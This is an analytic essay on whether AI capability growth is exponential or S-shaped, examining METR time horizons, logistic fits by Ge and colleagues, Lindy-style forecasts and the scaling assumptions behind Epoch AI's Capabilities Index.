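The difference in log-odds between scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 varies from system to system. The best contest system of 2024 scored 55.5% on the first version, and IntuitionLabs lists 2% to 4% for contest systems of that year on the second, a difference of about 3.7. The difference is 2.7 for Cognizant's small network and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5% and 90.4%. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore corresponds to about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 by the 2024 figures, but about 80% by Opus 5's. Faulty puzzles may be holding down the highest scores on ARC-AGI-1, or newer models may have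 had more practice on ARC-AGI-2. In either case, the shape of a curve joining the two tests would depend on which systems the analyst used to join them.

Progress can also be measured by how long the tasks take people. People need about half a minute for a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, five minutes in ARC-AGI-2 and, judging by the testing sessions, ten minutes for a game in ARC-AGI-3. The best systems passed 50% on the three tests in late 2024, December 2025 and the summer of 2026. The length of task on which they could score 50% therefore doubled about every four months between the first two dates, but only once in the next eight months or so. This slowdown may not be real, because the score on ARC-AGI-3 also penalises wasted actions. The three results don't yet fit a steady exponential, although several S-curves in succession, or multiplied together, can resemble one for a while.

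## The dispute over whether AI task length follows an exponential or an S-curve

In 2019, the longest software tasks that leading AI systems could complete half the time were ones that take a person about 2 seconds. By early 2026, they were ones that take a person about 12 hours. METR, the research organisation that measures these time horizons, describes their growth as exponential. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point. Their curve implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours, but a model released that month had a time horizon more than twice as long. Growth could still follow an S-curve with a higher ceiling, because it is very hard to estimate where a curve will level off from measurements taken before its inflection point.

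### Why the argument moved to software tasks

A test score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* raises this objection to four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor, drew exponential curves through AI test scores. One chart showed GDPval, a test in which experts compare an AI's work with that of human professionals. The curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on March 5, 2026, so it would have passed 100% before the end of April.

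A task length has no such limit and can in principle keep doubling, although twice the length need not mean twice the ability.

The switch to task length also moved the discussion away from vision and medicine. Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and few require the AI to look at an image. They count as pattern recognition only in the broad sense that includes everything a language model does. But they offer the longest series of AI results on a scale without a fixed maximum, which makes them a natural place to look for exponential growth.

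### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. The 170 tasks range from picking the right file out of a list of four (3 seconds) to making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives extreme times less weight than an ordinary average.

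An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. This S-curve describes one AI system's performance on tasks of different lengths and is unrelated to whether progress over time is S-shaped.

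By the same formula, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h · 4^(−1/β). METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β was between about 0.8 and 1. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% therefore reaches 80% only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. The two horizons grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

METR's time horizons measure task length by how long a person takes, not how long an AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI systems succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that rising horizons might only mean that people run AI systems for longer. A longer run doesn't raise the time horizon by itself, but a larger computing budget may help a system succeed.

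METR finally plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The exponential trend is therefore a finding that METR's method does not guarantee.

### Time horizons from 2019 to 2026

The table shows time horizons for some leading models. The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks to 228. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

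| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
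| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The last date is when METR published the result. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The January figures predate that correction.

The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
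|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

An exponential has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time for AI task length has shortened. On the larger set of tasks, task length grows 3.6-fold a year at the pace since 2019 and 17-fold a year at the pace since 2024. That counts against a single exponential, but growth has sped up, whereas on an S-curve it would slow down. The estimate since 2024 is based on few models, and changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

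*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. It links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it is a large part.

### The limits of METR's measurements

A time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but METR can only measure it with tasks that people have written. In January 2026 only 31 of the 228 tasks were at least 8 hours long, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the full set as "nearly saturated". METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

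*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects METR's trend forward and follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Leaving out models because they scored too high can make growth look slower than it was, but including them would mean guessing their horizons from a handful of tasks.

The human times are another source of error. METR gave contractors a few real problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, and an experienced employee might finish the same tasks in minutes.

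Uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons much more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in those times. An error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. If all the times are off by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. The slope would change if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

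METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

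### How fewer errors per step lengthen tasks

A simple model shows how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in task length. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the AI gets each step wrong with probability e, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is

p = (1 − e)^n

Setting p to 50% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

The table shows how many steps a system can complete at different error rates.

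| Error per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 11 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 89 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an AI can complete, even when accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.5%. If errors per step halve at regular intervals, as the errors of face recognition programs did for part of their history, task length grows exponentially.

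The model also shows how an S-curve could arise. Suppose that part of the error never goes away, such as steps whose instructions are ambiguous. If f is this floor and the rest of the error starts at a and halves every d years, the task length after t years is about

n = 0.69 / (f + a · 2^(−t/d))

This is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 0.69/f, where f is the error floor. A floor of 0.1% would limit the system to about 690 steps. The curve reaches its inflection point when the total error has fallen to twice the floor. Until then, removable errors outnumber permanent ones, so the growth in task length shows little sign of the ceiling.

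Toby Ord proposed a version of this model for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If so, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR measured a ratio of four to six, so success falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

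Repeated attempts also suggest that failures are rarely random. If they were, a system would usually succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

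The formula still works if e is instead the share of steps that the AI can't do at all. If 1% of the steps in software work are of this kind, a task made of 69 randomly chosen steps has a 50% chance of containing none of them. The AI will succeed or fail consistently on any given task, but halving e still doubles the task length at which it succeeds on half of tasks.

Real systems can also correct mistakes. METR found that 12 of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 involved repeating an action that had not worked, compared with 2 of 32 by the later model o1. If a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects half of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.5%. It can then complete tasks twice as long as a system that makes mistakes equally often but corrects none.

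### Video, spatial reasoning and work inside companies

METR also found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although time horizons differed between fields. It expects the longest horizons across all economically valuable work to be several powers of ten longer than the shortest.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little correlation between the time people needed to answer a question about a video and an AI's chance of answering it correctly, and that METR doubted time horizon was a sound measure for video. One possible reason is that people have to watch a long video to find a detail that is easy to recognise, so the time they need depends more on the video's length than on the question's difficulty.

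The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI in many recognition tasks that involve no searching. People recognise a familiar face almost instantly, yet the best programs of the 1990s missed most matches. Ord cites simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as things that people do quickly but AI systems struggle with. The growth of time horizons is therefore evidence about long chains of work, and it can't settle whether AI is getting exponentially better at recognising what is in a picture.

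Even within software, the pace depends on the test. For models released in 2024, METR calculated a doubling time of 143 days on its own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. METR suspects that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified underestimated how long the easy problems take, which would make early models look worse and growth look faster.

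The length of tasks AI can complete seems to be growing more slowly in work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. METR also found in its 2025 paper that AI did worse on messier tasks, but it improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.

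### The S-curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge and colleagues used METR's horizons for 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point on June 6, 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its 2025 paper, and by Ge and colleagues' account had found an inflection point far in the future.

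Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and the data. The error was 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Since the horizons are in minutes, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison gives the S-curve three advantages. Ge and colleagues chose its shape using the same 15 results they then scored it on, and it has three adjustable numbers where the exponential has two. They also fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes would have scored better than 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, the comparison is not rigorous.

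Fitting a curve to minutes rather than to their logarithms changes how much weight each model gets. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. If a curve is wrong by 50% for both, the squared error in minutes is about 1,000 times as large for the newer model. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

As a result, a few models from 2025 largely determine the S-curve. If a logistic curve has its inflection point in June 2025 and passes near the results from later that year, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute. That is wrong by a factor of at least five, but it adds less than 2 to the mean squared error. The S-curve can therefore fit the 2025 results well even though it fits most of the earlier growth badly.

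### Models released after the fit

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. Its ceiling is therefore a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

When the preprint appeared on February 9, 2026, METR had already published an estimate above its ceiling: a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in December. That result alone could not rule out the ceiling, because its 95% interval started at 110 minutes. On February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is about 12 hours.

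The next table compares that figure with several predictions. The exponential predictions start from GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025 and run for six months. The higher S-curve figure accounts for METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

| Prediction for February 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' S-curve, at its ceiling | 3.5 to 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 7 hours |
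| Doubling every 131 days | 9 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 hours |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The S-curve was furthest from the measurement, but METR's original seven-month trend was also too low. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May. The researcher's month-old forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

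One model's horizon is uncertain, but two successive models far above the curve's ceiling are strong evidence against that ceiling. They are weaker evidence against S-curves in general, because refitting the curve with the new results would give a later inflection point and a higher ceiling.

### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two abilities:

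h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the basic ability a model gains from its size and training data, and r is its ability to reason in intermediate steps, which is zero for models not trained to reason this way. Each follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point at November 21, 2024 for basic ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, basic ability had begun to level off, but rapid gains in reasoning hid the slowdown.

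They prove a theorem about a simpler version, in which several identical S-curves, evenly spaced in time, multiply together. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so with three factors the product first grows like e^(3x). After the first factor levels off, it grows roughly like e^(2x), then like e^x, and after the last inflection point it approaches a ceiling.

This simpler version can't explain METR's data. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, and so does that of a product of such curves, but time horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can speed up because of the 1 in its formula. While r is small, the term in brackets stays close to 1 and reasoning adds almost nothing. Once r is large, its growth adds to that of basic ability.

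The fitted model's predictions were no better. Ge and colleagues report that it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. At a doubling time of about seven months, task length would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to roughly six hours by then. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February. Multiplying S-curves could still be the right approach if the reasoning curve has a higher ceiling than the fit suggested.

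It also makes continued exponential growth depend on new S-curves arriving. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar history for the airspeed record. Engineers replaced propellers with turbojets and later with ramjets, and each technology improved until it reached its limits. The record then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Ge and colleagues argue that AI will level off too unless researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave open whether researchers will find one.

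Their later version for the machine-learning conference ICML makes a stronger claim in its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the preprint, they had asked whether capabilities were increasing exponentially and called continued exponential growth plausible. In both versions, they say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. Their argument supports that aim better than it supports the new title, since the later models contradict the plateau they fitted.

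### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

METR rejects the logistic curve partly because it sees no sign of a slowdown, but even if a ceiling existed, there would be no clear sign of one before the inflection point. METR's stronger reason is that when data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

A small calculation shows how large the effect is. Three measurements at equal intervals are just enough to determine a logistic curve. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are one divided by each measurement, the ceiling is

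K = (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂) / (z₁ · z₃ − z₂²)

Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour, doubles about once a year at first, and has a true ceiling of 100 hours. Its inflection point comes between the sixth and seventh year. One researcher measures it at the start and after two and four years, while another measures it at the start and after four and eight years. The table shows the ceiling, in hours, that each would calculate if one measurement were wrong by 10%.

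| Measurements | No error | Second 10% too high | Second 10% too low | Third 10% too high | Third 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3.9 and 13.9 hours | 100 | 35 | None | None | 42 |
| 1, 13.9 and 72.1 hours | 100 | 92 | 114 | 117 | 85 |

"None" means that the measurements fit faster-than-exponential growth, so the formula gives no positive ceiling. If all the data come from before the inflection point, a 10% error can cut the estimated ceiling by almost two thirds or change it to "None", but the same error changes the estimate by less than 20% if the data come from both sides.

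The uncertainty in METR's estimates is much larger than 10%. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it. Using more than three models reduces the effect of random errors, but the fit still depends on detecting a slight bend in noisy data.

METR's correction in March 2026 is a real example of how a 17% change in a single result can make a ceiling appear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about six months apart, and the first two had horizons of 60 and 214 minutes. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours, as METR first reported, the formula gives no ceiling. With the corrected 12 hours, it gives a ceiling of about 110 hours. Three models are far too few for a serious forecast, and METR's correction may have changed the other two horizons as well.

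Forecasters can do better if they know the ceiling from another source. Alexander gives the example of an epidemic, in which cases also follow an S-curve. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people can still catch the disease, so they don't have to infer the limit from the early cases. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the longest task an AI could complete.

### Alexander's 22% estimate

Alexander argues that people who expect a plateau often announce it too early. His three examples are United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, energy forecasts that solar power's growth would soon level off, and Ge and colleagues' S-curve. He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

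He instead suggests Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He counts seven years of rapid AI progress, from 2019 to 2026, and puts the chance that the trend ends within two more years at 22%.

The figure follows from assuming that people are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the share of that life that has already passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If seven years have passed, the whole life is 7/u years. The trend lasts more than two further years if 7/u is greater than 9, which means that u is less than 7/9. The chance of that is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that the trend ends sooner is

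1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

The same reasoning gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years. This estimate is based on a Pareto distribution, in which very long durations remain fairly likely. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI.

Alexander writes that the best guess for how long a trend will keep its shape is the time since its last change. This estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. He calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary start and mentions 2017 as another possibility. METR's data suggest later dates, because the doubling time is shorter for models released since 2023 or 2024.

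| Start of the trend | Years elapsed by 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% |

By Alexander's rule, the faster pace since 2024 has an even chance of ending by 2028. Time horizons could then plateau, return to doubling every seven months, or start doubling even faster.

People are also probably not observing AI at a random moment. They began to argue about its growth because the growth had become remarkable, which could happen early in a trend or shortly before the trend runs into limits. Lindy's law gives no way to tell which of these is the case.

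Alexander uses the rule only as a default and says understanding the causes of a trend is better. Some of those causes are measurable. In its 2025 paper, METR says limits on computing power could slow the growth of time horizons, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Neither effect depends on how many years the trend has lasted.

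## How the choice of scale changes the shape of the curve

Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year. The two curves mostly show the same progress, because the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. Nobody has shown that either scale is proportional to ability, so we can't tell from either curve whether ability is growing exponentially. Error rates in image recognition have a similar limitation. Halving the error rate on a test means half as many mistakes, but it doesn't show that visual ability has doubled.

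### The same models in points and in minutes

Epoch AI compared the two measures and found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises in nearly a straight line with its capability score (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score before Epoch AI rescales it for the published index. The table compares the formula's results with METR's measurements from January 2026.

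| Model | Capability score | Time horizon by the formula | Measured time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 120 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the capability score rose by 1.05, while the measured time horizon grew 61-fold. Under the formula, the horizon doubles each time the score rises by 0.19. Epoch AI gives a similar rule for the published index, which has smaller units. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Under this relationship, the time horizon grows exponentially when the capability score rises in a straight line.

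### How the index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI built the index because most benchmarks stop separating the best models within one to three years. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score rises with capability. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that such a benchmark is very sensitive within that range and nearly useless outside it.

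A program estimates C, D and α by adjusting them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

A model's scores on two benchmarks can be used to estimate how much harder one is than the other. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and at 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the log-odds of each score equal the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The log-odds of 78% are 1.27, so the model is 1.27 units above OTIS Mock AIME's difficulty. The log-odds of 19% are −1.45, so it is 1.45 units below FrontierMath's. FrontierMath is therefore 2.72 units harder.

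Suppose another model takes only FrontierMath and scores 50%. That puts it 1.45 units above GPT-5 mini, and the formula predicts that it would score σ(2.72), or 94%, on OTIS Mock AIME. The index can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models have taken both tests.

Percentage growth in the index is meaningless because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI first set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. It then rescaled the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the published index, but it was 35% or 46% higher on the original scale, depending on the version of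 Claude.

### What sets the size of a unit

According to Epoch AI, a gain from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on August 4, 2026. He argues that the distances between models come from an assumption about σ, the link function that converts test scores into distances on the capability scale.

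Epoch AI used the conventional logistic curve for σ. It also tried a linear link, in which the score rises in direct proportion to capability until it reaches 100%. Both fitted the data about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic link and 0.868 for the linear one. The next table applies both to four hypothetical models taking the same test.

| Model | Score | Gain with the linear link | Gain with the logistic link | Odds of a right answer |
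|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | – | 1.0 |
| Second | 73% | 0.23 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Third | 88% | 0.15 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Fourth | 95% | 0.07 | 1.0 | 19 |

With the linear link, progress slows by more than two thirds. With the logistic link, progress is steady and the odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 each time. One reader pointed out in reply to Lewis that a straight line on this kind of index is equivalent to exponential growth in odds.

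The choice of link matters less for the whole index than for a single test. Lewis thinks a different link would change some gaps between similar models but not the broad trend. He also found that index values correlate at 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. But ranks don't show how far apart models are. A company that released 100 slightly better versions of a model, instead of only the last one, would raise the top rank by 100 without making any more progress. The index's straight line is therefore weak evidence that equal gains in points are equal gains in ability.

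When Epoch AI extended its data back to GPT-3, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the later step less impressive. Epoch AI suggests that this mismatch arose partly because a series of models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and partly because its data on older models are sparse. Lewis argues that the intervals are a product of the model's assumptions and were unlikely to match people's impressions.

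### Steady scores and exponential time horizons

METR's time horizons avoid some of these problems because they have a natural zero and unit. But Lewis points out that METR's formula is almost the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time humans take in place of difficulty. As a result, the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks the model completes. The horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points, so if the share rises by 18 points a year, the horizon grows about eightfold a year.

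The spread of task lengths explains this 6-point figure. METR's original tasks ran from about 1 second to around 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model would have to complete another 6% of the tasks to double its horizon.

METR's method doesn't guarantee exponential growth, because the share of completed tasks still had to rise steadily. A METR researcher, replying to a similar argument online, explained that the team had deliberately chosen tasks with a wide range of lengths, but had to establish by experiment that a model's chance of success follows a logistic curve as tasks take people longer. The result could have been different, and in some other fields human time was a poor guide to how difficult tasks were for models. Another METR employee noted that curves other than the logistic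 give the same exponential trend.

Lewis accepts that the relationship is an empirical finding and offers an explanation for it, which is that people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them:

time taken = 10^(difficulty − ability)

Lewis proposes a scale on which a task one unit harder takes ten times as long, and a person one unit more able finishes it in a tenth of the time. He cites psychological research in which completion times differ more by a factor than by a fixed amount, and the large gap in speed between METR's staff and its contractors on the same tasks. If he is right, the logarithm of a time horizon measures difficulty, and each doubling of the horizon adds 0.3 units. Exponential growth in the time horizon would then be steady growth in the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do.

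The METR researcher also thinks that the time a task takes grows roughly exponentially with its complexity, because a complex task breaks down into several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If the simplest task takes one minute and every other task consists of three tasks from the level below, tasks at successive levels take 1, 3, 9 and 27 minutes. A system that masters one more level each year then improves linearly when measured in levels and exponentially when measured in minutes. Lewis and METR can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to measure ability in levels or minutes.

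Lewis argues against using hours because they give strange results. By his figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. On the 80% horizon, it would have added only about 40% as much.

This is an appeal to intuition, and any quantity that more than doubles between two releases produces the same result. Lewis concedes that people may perceive ability logarithmically, as they roughly do with brightness and loudness. The METR researcher says a doubled horizon doesn't feel like a doubled ability because the user steps in half as often, but each intervention takes longer since there is more unfamiliar work to check. The researcher guesses that a doubling might speed up long tasks by a factor of only about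 1.2.

### New benchmarks and the acceleration of 2024

The index has followed a nearly straight line only since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

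Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have produced the same pattern. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these tasks, so adding the benchmarks changed the index's measure of general capability to favour reasoning models.

The newer benchmarks are also steeper. Lewis calculates that their average slope is about 1.5 times that of the older ones, or about twice without a correction that Epoch AI uses to keep the slopes small. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a year and a new benchmark has a true slope of 2, so the log-odds of a right answer rise by 2 a year. If the program wrongly gives the benchmark a slope of 1, capability seems to rise by 2 units a year.

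The program estimates every slope, so in principle it can correct for this. The correction depends on the assumption that scores on all benchmarks follow curves of the same logistic shape. Without that assumption, the scores show only the order of the models.

METR's tasks may have a similar problem. The shortest quarter come from a set of single-step software actions, and most of the others from a set of longer projects. The share of tasks that models completed began to rise faster at about 25%, where the tasks become mostly longer projects. Because errors accumulate over many steps, raising the success rate on single steps from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing ten in a row from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration once models start completing the longer projects.

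A strange result supports the idea that the two sets don't fit a single curve. Counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes reduces its estimated time horizon by roughly 25%. The perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, and the index may have corrected for the difference properly. Much easier or harder benchmarks may also appear to have shallow slopes only because most models score near 0% or 100% on them. A more direct test would be to recalculate the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this because the remaining data would be so sparse that noise could hide a real acceleration.

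### Epoch AI's evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for an acceleration in four measures: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a programming test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, checked how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated this as the series grew longer. In the first three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

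Epoch AI also filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and the conclusions stayed the same. But all the curves used the finished scores, so if the change in benchmarks had distorted the scale, a curve with the same distortion would still predict new scores well.

In an earlier test, Epoch AI recalculated the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in the original units in 95% of cases, so the average pace doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But the test doesn't directly answer Lewis, because random omissions don't remove a bias that most of the newer benchmarks share.

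The method Epoch AI used to date the change is also prone to false positives. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the pace increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of Epoch AI's threshold of 2.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and Lewis and Epoch AI offer different explanations. Lewis points out that it is a single test with a shallow slope, so newer, steeper benchmarks could not distort its trend. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend is hard to detect.

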